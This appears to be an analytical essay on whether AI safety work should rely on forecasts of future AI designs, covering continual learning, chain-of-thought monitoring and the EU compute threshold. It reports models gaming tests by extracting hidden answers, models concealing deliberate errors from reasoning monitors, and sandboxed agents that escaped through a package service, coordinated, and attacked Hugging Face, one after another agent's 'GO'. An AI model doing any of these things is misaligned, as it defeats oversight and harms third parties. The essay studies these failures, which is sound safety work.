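Thinking about the agent's form also suggests a remedy for the last problem. Developers could delay each update until the monitor has approved the output, so that the agent never learns from output the monitor rejected. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes other remedies, such as separating the parts of a model that learn from the parts that keep it safe, or testing the model again whenever it has changed too much from the released version.

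A simpler response would be to forbid learning after release. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual learning for systems trained by reward, objects that a frozen system isn't safe either, because the world changes until the system performs badly or needs people to step in. Learning may also improve safety. If an agent keeps its memories in plain language, a monitor can read them, and developers may be able to correct a fault soon after it appears.

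A lot of this reasoning requires only one fact about the future system, that it will keep learning after release. A regulator who knew only that could require new tests every month, but she wouldn't know whether the testers should read the agent's notes, compare its weights with the original weights, or examine many copies that share one memory. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It predicts that continual learning will undermine rules that apply to a model as released, and says that how much later monitoring would help depends on how developers implement the learning.

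### Assumptions about a machine nobody has seen

Sotala came to a similar worry through his AI strategy research on how quickly an AI might become superintelligent and how it might cause a disaster. In *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more*, he recalls that his work kept depending on what AGI would be like, and that a whole paper might be meaningless if any one of his assumptions failed. He eventually gave up the research because he could not see how to make it useful while he knew so little about AGI.

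If a paper relies on five independent assumptions like these, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

Herd tries to reduce this ignorance by predicting what developers will build. Sotala argued in 2022 for doing capabilities research early enough to leave time to study the actual systems. His example was InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that gave confident but nonsensical answers when it lacked the relevant information. Researchers could use the model to study something close to deception, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to stop this behavior.

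Wentworth agreed in the comments that alignment researchers need to understand how AGI works. But he pointed out that most capabilities work doesn't attempt this, since people can make a system more capable while barely understanding how it works. Sotala answered that trial and error might have to come first, since nobody could have examined the inner workings of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, before it existed.

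Wentworth's point also limits what Herd can learn from a forecast, since knowing a system's technical form does not reveal its mechanism. If agents keep notes, as forecast, a note could change what an agent means by "people", but whether and how often this will happen depends on the mechanism. Researchers can still use the forecast to decide what to test.

### Two forecasts

Herd gives a probability of 50 to 90 per cent that the first AI able to take control will be a language model with added faculties. He admits that his 2023 forecasts were largely wrong about speed and order. One critic objected to how he reasons from current technology, comparing it to old science fiction in which paradoxes baffle robots because computers run on logic. The critic gave the example that today's language models are easy to trick into breaking their rules, but a system able to do research and correct its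 own biases might not be. Herd conceded this example but defended the method, arguing that a premise that is probably true allows much more specific work than no premise.

Byrnes makes a rival forecast in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He expects language models to give way to a new kind of AI that learns by the same methods as the human brain. It would be a *reinforcement learner*, a system that tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and comes to favour the actions that earned more. It would also predict the results of its actions and learn to judge a plan before trying it. Byrnes thinks that, for safety purposes, it would be more like MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program, than like a language model.

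He argues that the two kinds of AI would get their abilities from different sources, and illustrates this with numbers he calls somewhat made up. Before any training, a language model might find a difficult proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. After learning to predict human text, its chance might be 0.1 per cent, and after later training with rewards, 30 per cent. The first stage multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and the later stages multiply it by only 300. On these numbers, nearly all of the model's ability would come from imitating people. Since people who write kindly are not usually planning a betrayal, a model that imitates them will tend to keep behaving kindly.

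Byrnes's learner would get its goals from a reward that programmers had written, and would not imitate anyone. It might watch a man queue and get an ice cream, and so learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but it would not join the queue unless it already wanted one. In the same way, it could learn exactly what kindness looks like without acquiring any reason to be kind. Rewards written by programmers also often have loopholes. For example, one program avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. Programmers could penalise any bad behaviour they notice, but the learner might learn only to avoid getting caught.

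| | Herd's forecast | Byrnes's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Language model with memory, self-monitoring and planning | Reinforcement learner that works like the brain |
| Main source of ability | Imitating human text | Reward and planning |
| Main failure to prepare for | Goals that shift as the agent learns and reflects | Ruthless pursuit of a badly written reward |
| Main line of defence | A central goal of following instructions, and review of its plans | A reward that makes kindness worthwhile in itself |

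Defences against one of these systems might do little against the other. Herd's plan benefits from language models reasoning largely in English, and he thinks other kinds of AGI would be much harder to align, partly because they wouldn't reason that way. Byrnes also doubts that weaker AIs could supervise the system he expects. If it had spent six months building up a company, a supervisor who checked one decision in a thousand would first have to learn everything the system had learned, which would take almost as much work as checking every decision.

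But both men expect the system to keep learning. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would change its weights constantly as it worked things out, so even one that started with good intentions would gradually become a different AGI. His plan for 2026, narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025), includes work on what continuous learning means for alignment. Their agreement is weaker evidence because both take the brain as a guide. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of machine-learning research, argues separately that AGI will require agents that improve after release, because a general intelligence has to cope with a world and a set of tasks that keep changing.

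Herd's third premise is therefore much more likely to hold for broad features of future systems than for whole designs. Researchers with conflicting forecasts can agree that future systems will learn after release, but they disagree about where the systems' goals will come from, which matters at least as much for restricting them.

### When a tailored plan is worth the bet

How confident must researchers be in a forecast before they build a plan around it? Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan tailored to one form has a 0.5 chance of working if the forecast is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. A general plan has a 0.3 chance either way. If p is the probability that the forecast is right, the tailored plan works with probability

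0.5p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.4p.

The tailored plan's probability of working exceeds the general plan's 0.3 only if p is above 50 per cent. At the bottom of Herd's range, the tailored plan would be no better than the general one, and at the top it would work with probability 0.46. Someone who gave Herd's forecast only a 20 per cent chance would expect the tailored plan to work with probability 0.18 and should choose the general plan.

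The threshold depends on the invented numbers. If a shortage of time reduced the general plan's chance of success to 0.2 and left the tailored plan unaffected, the tailored plan would be the better choice whenever p was above 25 per cent. Herd's fourth premise amounts to the claim that a shortage of time will hurt general plans in roughly this way, but nobody has measured by how much.

The relevant p is also lower than it may seem, because it is the probability that the forecast is right about everything the plan relies on, which is usually more than the broad type of system. Suppose a researcher gives augmented language models a 70 per cent chance, and thinks such a system would have a 60 per cent chance of keeping its memories in readable text. A plan that needs both has a p of 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. The tailored plan would then have a 0.27 probability of working, slightly lower than the general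 plan's. Sotala's worry about piling up assumptions applies to forecasts as well, because each detail that makes a plan more specific could turn out to be wrong.

Researchers can avoid some of this risk by planning for features that several forms share. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plan for any system that keeps learning works with probability 0.4 if Herd's forecast is right and 0.25 if it is wrong.

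| Chance that Herd's forecast is right | Tailored plan | Plan for a shared feature | General plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.325 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.355 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 0.385 | 0.30 |

The plan for a shared feature is the best of the three when the chance is between about 33 and 60 per cent. So people who are quite unsure which forecast to believe can still gain from thinking about the technical form of future AI.

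The calculation treats the choice as all or nothing, but the field can divide its researchers among several plans. Herd recommends prediction as a useful bet alongside other work. To support that, he only needs to show that a few more people would contribute more by working on forecasts than by doing other work. This could be true even if his own forecast had less than a 50% chance of being right.

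*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* (2026), from the same series as Herd's collaborative post, looks for measures that would help with several kinds of learning agent. One is to give developers more reason to store memories as text. Another is to train a model's character so thoroughly that even direct changes to its weights would not easily override it. Both measures would apply to several ways of adding memory to a language model, but probably not to Byrnes's learner, which would have no character drawn from human writing to reinforce.

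*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, describes a procedure that depends less on the AI's technical form. Developers collect a machine's experience while it works, update the model offline, and test the new version on old tasks, new tasks and safety limits. They release it only if it passes. This could work for a language-model agent or a reinforcement learner, as long as the system can do its job between updates without learning. Byrnes's AGI would solve problems by changing its weights while it works, so freezing them between tests would make it much less useful and give its developers a strong reason to drop the procedure.

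## How safety claims based on technical form have held up

Herd's argument depends on foreseeing parts of a system before anyone has built it, and some past attempts to do this can now be checked. In the spring of 2023, hobbyists and researchers began turning language models into agents with programs such as AutoGPT, which had GPT-4 split a user's goal into smaller tasks and check each result. AutoGPT often repeated itself or got sidetracked, but people could see what such an agent consisted of, and some of them made claims about its future and safety specific enough to be proven wrong.

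### Three forecasts from 2023

Herd expected agents to improve quickly, though he wouldn't give dates. They lacked memory and executive function, but both looked easy to add. Tinkering with an agent cost little compared with training a new model, so individuals and small companies could join in. Each improvement would also make the others more useful.

He later admitted that he was largely wrong about speed and order. AutoGPT and similar systems did not quickly become useful, and memory has only recently begun to help. He was right that developers would put great effort into chains of thought, and from 2024 onwards leading models reasoned at length in words before they answered. His mistake about speed probably did little harm to safety research, since anyone who studied agent memory in 2023 was merely early. His mistake about order could have done more harm, because researchers who relied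 on it would have prepared for lasting memory first, when they needed to study long written reasoning.

Christiano made a riskier forecast about *reward hacking*, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a robot whose designers wanted it to stack red bricks on blue ones. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano argued that agents like AutoGPT didn't have this problem because they pursued a goal through steps that a person would rate highly, and nobody had to express the goal as a number. It seemed to him that these agents could become about as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared.

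In June, METR (2026), an evaluation group that began as a team at Christiano's own research centre, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but reward hacking spoiled the measurement. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and used methods that the tasks disallowed. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent program.

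| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. METR also cautions that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

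Christiano's claim has failed as a forecast about the industry. Serious reward hacking arrived while agents still fell short of people in at least one important kind of work, since METR did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) discusses research on reducing reward hacking that Anthropic had published by November 2025. But Christiano's reasoning applied to agents assembled from parts that each do something a person can understand, and he excluded systems that developers optimise from end to end. OpenAI trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards measurable success, so Sol is a poor test of his claim, which may still be true of agents without such training. This does little to help anyone who relied on the claim, because the phrase "language-model agents" still accurately described what companies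 were building after changes in training had removed the reason for thinking those agents safe.

Newer models do not all cheat more than older ones. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of Sol's successor, gives rates of 48 per cent for Sol without production safeguards and zero for Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did find Astra going beyond its targets, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out.

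Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini put a number on how much safer language agents would be. They started from an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who multiplied four probabilities, each conditional on people building AGI and on the earlier ones coming true. They are the chances that

- AGI that doesn't seek power is much harder to build than AGI that does (0.4),
- some systems meet situations that set off power-seeking (0.65),
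- the power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses control (0.4), and
- this amounts to an existential catastrophe (0.95).

The product is about 0.10. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents make the first three less likely, because people can give them goals in plain English and read their plans. They worked through a strong and a modest version of the argument:

0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005

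0.2 × 0.49 × 0.2 × 0.95 ≈ 0.019

The strong version cuts the risk 200-fold and the modest one about fivefold. They concluded that language agents should lower the estimate by roughly a factor of ten.

Nothing that has happened so far could refute that factor, because a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and a 1 per cent risk look the same until the catastrophe happens or becomes impossible. The assumptions behind it are easier to check. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought that stating a goal in English would effectively end worries about badly specified rewards, but Sol cheated despite having its instructions in English. However, a clearer instruction cut Astra's out-of-bounds attacks from 12 per cent of runs to 0.4 per cent, and nobody could have corrected the brick-flipping robot that way.

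They also thought a language model inside an agent would have no reason to mislead anyone, since it wouldn't know that its output was driving an agent. That assumption now looks wrong. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum.

Someone might accept the modest version but no longer believe that language agents make safe AGI easier to build. The first number would then return to 0.4, giving a risk of 3.7 per cent. If they also stopped believing that people will detect and stop power-seeking by reading an agent's plans, the third number would return to 0.4 and the risk would rise to 7.4 per cent, most of the way back to Carlsmith's estimate. The risk estimate therefore depends a good deal on whether people can still read what these agents are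 thinking.

### Why models reason in words

A language model produces one *token* (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. For each token, it passes numbers through a stack of layers, each building on the results of the layer below. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts the number of layers in leading models at around 100. If a calculation has 1,000 sequential steps and each layer performs one, a single pass completes a tenth of it, so the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back on the next pass. Developers introduced these written steps, called chains of thought, to make models better at hard problems, and people's ability to read them was a bonus.

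As a safeguard, developers can have a second model, the monitor, read this text and raise an alarm when it reveals a forbidden plan. The text is most useful when a model's actions reveal little. A command that deletes a database is visibly harmful, but a wrong answer in a safety test looks the same whether the model didn't know the right answer or failed on purpose. OpenAI believes this kind of monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running.

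Monitoring a model's written reasoning is a safeguard that depends on technical form, because a model that can do something harmful within a single pass does not need to write about it first. As *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes, Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that people have this safeguard by luck and might lose it. They and others warned against penalising particular content in the reasoning during training. A model penalised for writing that it intends to cheat may stop writing this but keep cheating. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* adds that a badly specified reward can also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

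A change of architecture could remove a model's need to reason in words. In a design known as *recurrence*, the model would send the numbers from its top layer straight back to the bottom and continue thinking. Its intermediate results would be lists of thousands of numbers, which researchers have barely begun to interpret. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that experimental models already reason this way and that companies have a commercial motive to adopt the design, because language is a bottleneck. They also list five conditions for monitoring a model's written reasoning to work: the reasoning must exist and be necessary for difficult work; people must be able to read it; it must reflect the computation the model actually performed; the monitor must recognise harmful behaviour in it; and the text must reveal more than the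 model's actions do.

### What the measurements found

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) introduced a set of tests that OpenAI now applies to new models. In each test, one model performs a task and a monitor answers a question about what that model did. Some tests add a hint to the task and ask whether the hint influenced the model's answer. Others ask which steps the model took on a maths problem, or whether it gamed a programming task. The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent and clears 80 per cent scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

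Monitors did much better in these tests when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only actions, and they generally improved as the reasoning got longer. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that chain-of-thought monitorability fell substantially from Sol to Astra. Most of the gap came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, and sometimes none. When OpenAI compared chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests but not all. In one set of health questions, for example, a hint shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification.

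Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had considered this last possibility in 2023. Turpin and colleagues had found that older models could follow a bias in the prompt without mentioning it. The two philosophers tried similar prompts on GPT-4, saw no such effect, and decided not to worry much.

OpenAI and AISI also measured abilities that could weaken monitoring later. OpenAI tested how far a model can control its reasoning, using more than 13,000 tasks that each pair an ordinary exam or programming problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as writing it entirely in lower-case letters. A high score is a concern because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to do so without being told to. AISI tested the same ability. It also measured how long a maths problem a model can solve half the time without any written reasoning, with length again defined as the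 time a person needs. OpenAI also told each model to answer some questions wrongly on purpose and conceal this, then counted how many of the deliberate errors a monitor could detect from the reasoning alone.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (OpenAI, chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
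| Maths time horizon without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate errors detected from reasoning, after an instruction to conceal them | nearly 100% | below 11% |

GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier model, followed the instructions in only 1.7 per cent of chains of that length. AISI warns that the maths result may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems in training. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice. The last row comes from a test in which OpenAI asked for concealment, so it measures what Astra can do, but not how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI still concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model secretly tried to fail tests.

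The safeguard worked much better on tasks that require long reasoning. OpenAI asked both models to secretly solve maths problems, which take Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, while doing a programming job. Neither model managed to do this unnoticed. A monitor with access to the reasoning and actions always caught Astra working on the problems. OpenAI infers that the danger may be largely confined to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning.

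Even if a model needs its chain of thought, what it writes there may not be informative. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found cases in which a model needed its chain of thought and a monitor reading it still missed what had influenced the answer. The study covered only harmless behaviour in models with at most 31 billion parameters, and it did not establish the cause.

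Other companies reported milder results. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than an earlier Mythos model. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, but found its reasoning legible and, after adjusting for length, no easier for the model to control. The companies use different tests, so nobody can rank their models from these disclosures.

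It is also unclear why Astra changed. Two days before Astra's release, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built the model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought this, if true, might be the worst single development for AI safety so far (Hashim 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable (Kahn 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*). By November, OpenAI had still not categorically confirmed the design.

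OpenAI is quite confident that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and fairly confident that the company put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training. It found that this control grew during reinforcement learning, alongside the model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. Outsiders can't check any of this yet, which is one reason Davies and Bearman want qualified third parties to see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture.

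Lower monitorability also makes a drop in detected misbehaviour harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks. If the monitor caught nine in ten cases of misbehaviour by Sol but only four or five in ten by Astra, Astra would receive about half as many flags even if it misbehaved just as often. Astra's actions revealed more than Sol's in OpenAI's tests, so a weaker monitor probably isn't the whole explanation. But METR, after finding Sol's misbehaviour fairly overt, had warned in June that it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

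### What a short-lived safeguard is worth

People who favour predicting technical form can claim this history as a success. In 2023, Herd considered reasoning in English the greatest safety advantage of language-model agents. He also warned that this advantage could be lost if developers moved the core of the processing out of natural language, or if training pushed models to hide meanings in ordinary text. Korbak and colleagues repeated the warning about training while companies could still act on it. METR credits OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought, among other practices, with making Sol's misbehaviour visible. Because researchers knew where the weak point was, they had tests ready when Astra arrived.

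A sceptic can read the same history as a warning. Leading models began to reason at length in 2024, and by September 2026 OpenAI, the largest developer, was reporting a substantial loss of the safeguard. Nobody had designed it, and companies have a commercial reason to abandon the feature it depends on. Knowing that it was fragile did not preserve it either. OpenAI measured the decline, published it, drew heavy criticism and still released Astra, so Davies and Bearman doubt that pressure on a company's reputation will be enough to protect the safeguard.

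Whether a safeguard that stays useful for two or three years is worth building depends on how much work it takes. Monitoring the chain of thought took little work to start because the models were already writing the text. A safeguard that takes six months to build and works for two years is probably worth having, but one that takes three years to build will never be used if the form it needs disappears after two. A researcher who predicts a technical form therefore also needs some idea of how long it will last, and Herd's errors about speed and order suggest that timing is harder to predict than form.

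OpenAI is now looking into *activation monitoring*, which reads a network's internal numbers directly. This could work on a model that doesn't write out its reasoning, but it also depends on the network's form. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* points out that present methods for interpreting those numbers might not carry over to a different kind of network. Monitoring actions depends much less on how a model thinks. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor that saw both actions and reasoning missed almost nothing. But when Astra deliberately gave wrong answers on a multiple-choice test, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of them, even though it could see everything the model did.

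## Restrictions meant to work whatever the system's form

People who doubt that anyone can forecast the form of future AI can still propose restrictions that don't seem to depend on that form. Lawmakers can regulate every system whose developer used more than a certain amount of computing power. Engineers can run a system on a computer with no outside connection. Theorists can look for facts that would hold for any goal-directed system. If such measures worked well enough, Herd's forecasts would be helpful but not necessary. Whether they do depends on what their users must assume about the system, which is often more than it seems.

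### A law that counts operations

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a *systemic risk*. These companies must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, lawmakers presume that a model is this capable if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. A computer that performed a billion billion operations a second would take nearly four months to perform that many.

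A regulator can apply this threshold without knowing how the model works. Training compute is also one of the few facts about a future system that people can know before it is built, because companies must reserve computing power well before they train a large model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes that companies can therefore forecast whether a model will cross the threshold. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will.

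The link between compute and capability comes from how companies used to build models. They put about 99 per cent of the computing into *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict text, and the rest into *post-training*, which includes learning to follow instructions. Around September 2024, researchers developed better ways to train models to reason before they answer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these methods can match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. For example, a developer that spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

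OpenAI seems to have taken advantage of this. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI development, concluded that GPT-5 likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks such as coding. Every earlier GPT model had used more than the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations to continue the pattern.

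The same saving could take a model below the EU's threshold. Suppose a company once needed 5 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training to reach some dangerous capability, plus a hundredth as much post-training. If it can now reach that capability with a tenth of the pre-training, the total is

5 × 10²⁴ + 5 × 10²³ = 5.5 × 10²⁴,

which is little more than half the threshold. The new model would be just as dangerous as the old one, but the presumption would no longer apply to it.

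Epoch AI expected this saving to be a temporary break in the trend. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. If reasoning training started at a hundredth of the pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and further increases would then be expensive. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Even if large training runs return, 10²⁵ operations will produce a more capable model than they did when lawmakers chose the number.

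Lawmakers could adjust a compute threshold to account for better training, but it would still not count the computing a model uses to answer questions. After training, users can let a model reason about a question for seconds or for days, and it may be able to do more the longer it reasons. Herd and Byrnes both expect future systems to keep learning after release, in which case they would have no final training total. A compute threshold therefore suits a particular kind of system, one that its developer trains once and that then answers quickly without changing.

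The Act provides ways to correct some of these errors. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced models, and a company whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that its model is not that capable. The Commission can also add benchmarks or other indicators, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* lists other influences on systemic risk that the law recognises, including a model's autonomy and its access to tools. Officials need to know how capable a model is to use these powers, so the compute threshold mainly helps them decide which models to examine first.

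The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary, but governments and experts have disagreed about how. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi 2025), France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). A higher threshold would exempt models that cross the present one only because computing has become cheap, but it would also exempt more models that reach a dangerous capability through efficient training. A lower threshold would have the opposite effects, so no number can remove both errors.

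### The agents that got out

Isolating a system seems to require less knowledge of how it works than setting a legal threshold does. Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for checking what programs will do, but a computer with no outside connection contains dangerous programs just as well as harmless ones. In practice, engineers usually leave some connection open because the system needs it for its work, as OpenAI did in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

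OpenAI tested how well two of its models could exploit flaws in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an unusually persistent research model that it never planned to release. The models ran as tens of thousands of agents, each in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI intended to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other, but it let them use an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents left messages for one another through this service and reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in it.

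According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

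Nobody had told the agents to do this. Many of them had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the work, but they believed the automatic scorer would check how they had got the answers. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI put more weight on their search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

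OpenAI was running the tests to find out how capable the models were, so its engineers had to build the sandbox before they knew what it would have to withstand. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they had balanced security against usefulness based on the threat as they then understood it. They underestimated what the agents could do, particularly together. METR found that the agents reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. OpenAI would have missed this if it had tested a single agent.

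OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than any in its products, and agents that reasoned longer were more likely to find the message board and take part. A threshold on training compute would have treated a model the same however long it reasoned. It is also unclear how far the EU's duties would have covered the model behind most of the attack, because those duties apply to companies that put a model on the market or use it internally to provide a service.

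OpenAI's engineers had built each agent and knew its technical form, but they didn't foresee that separate agents would acquire a shared memory. OpenAI found that an agent usually left the first note as a reminder to itself, and that others then came across it and realised they could communicate. Herd expected developers to add lasting memory to agents deliberately, but here the agents improvised it from a service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose. The company thinks this behaviour grew out of training models to work in teams. Someone who had thought about these features of the design might have predicted the message board, but OpenAI could have prevented it without predicting it, by using a package service that kept each agent's activity separate.

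People know least about the computation that led some agents to join the attack and others to refuse. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused, but carried on after another agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted "GO". Other agents read the same message board and declined to take part because they considered the attack unethical. OpenAI reviewed the model's training and found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for probing the systems around them, and that agents did this more often as training went on. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to trace the motives behind such incidents and how those motives arose in training. Knowing this could help developers train agents that choose to stay in the sandbox, but engineers don't need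 it to build a better sandbox.

OpenAI also had several chances to stop the agents with what it already knew. An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alarm led security staff to an earlier round of the same test, in which agents were already using the package service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call decided not to stop the test. After the service broke down on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it and closed the known routes. But the leaders of that response didn't realise what the messages meant, and testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day the agents were communicating again, and within hours more than 50 of them had found the new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI discovered the attack after an alarm on 19 July.

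OpenAI hadn't applied its monitors of written reasoning to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It had also left out the instructions and control program it uses for ChatGPT. In later tests, adding these reduced a model's attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

The main failures were therefore in engineering and in the response to warnings, and OpenAI made them worse by underestimating how capable the agents were. Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, the company at fault. METR examined the agents' behaviour from about 7 July, but it didn't assess OpenAI's response or verify the company's report. It also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records. Still, OpenAI had little reason to invent warnings that it had ignored.

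After the attack, OpenAI removed the package service from its research sandboxes and at first blocked all their outgoing traffic. Blocking all traffic requires little knowledge about an agent, but it makes the agent less useful. Engineers who want to restore a connection must estimate what the agent could do with it, and that estimate may be wrong for next year's agents.

OpenAI also recommends several independent safeguards, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. Suppose one barrier separates agents from each other, another separates them from the internet, and each has a one in ten chance of failing. The chance that both fail is one in a hundred if they are independent, but it could be close to one in ten if both depend on the same package service, because a single flaw might defeat both. An engineer can look for shared weaknesses by studying the sandbox, without knowing what sort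 of AI will run inside it.

### A theory of anything that pursues goals

Researchers at MIRI hoped that theory could help with systems nobody had built. In 2018, MIRI researcher Nate Soares described the aim of its research as *deconfusion*, which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. Eight plus infinity is infinity, so subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that eight equals zero. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about such questions, but a student today can avoid the mistake because later mathematicians developed clearer concepts.

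Soares thought that researchers were similarly confused about what it means to aim an AI at a goal. For instance, a program that plays Go seems unlikely to take over the world because it reasons only about a board. An AGI would reason about the world itself, but Soares couldn't say precisely what makes something inside a machine a representation of the world. He also worried that developers could build AGI without answering such questions. Evolution, which involves no understanding, selected for genes that spread, and it produced people who pursue their own goals and use birth control. Developers who select an AI for good performance might likewise get one with goals they never intended.

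MIRI compared this situation to trying to land on the Moon before anyone understood calculus or Newton's mechanics. People might point the rocket straight at the Moon and miss, because the Moon would travel about 265,000 kilometres during a three-day flight, more than 70 times its own width. To work out where to aim, they would need Newton's laws rather than a better engine, and those laws apply to any rocket, whatever its fuel. If alignment had laws as general as these, researchers could learn them without predicting the form of AGI.

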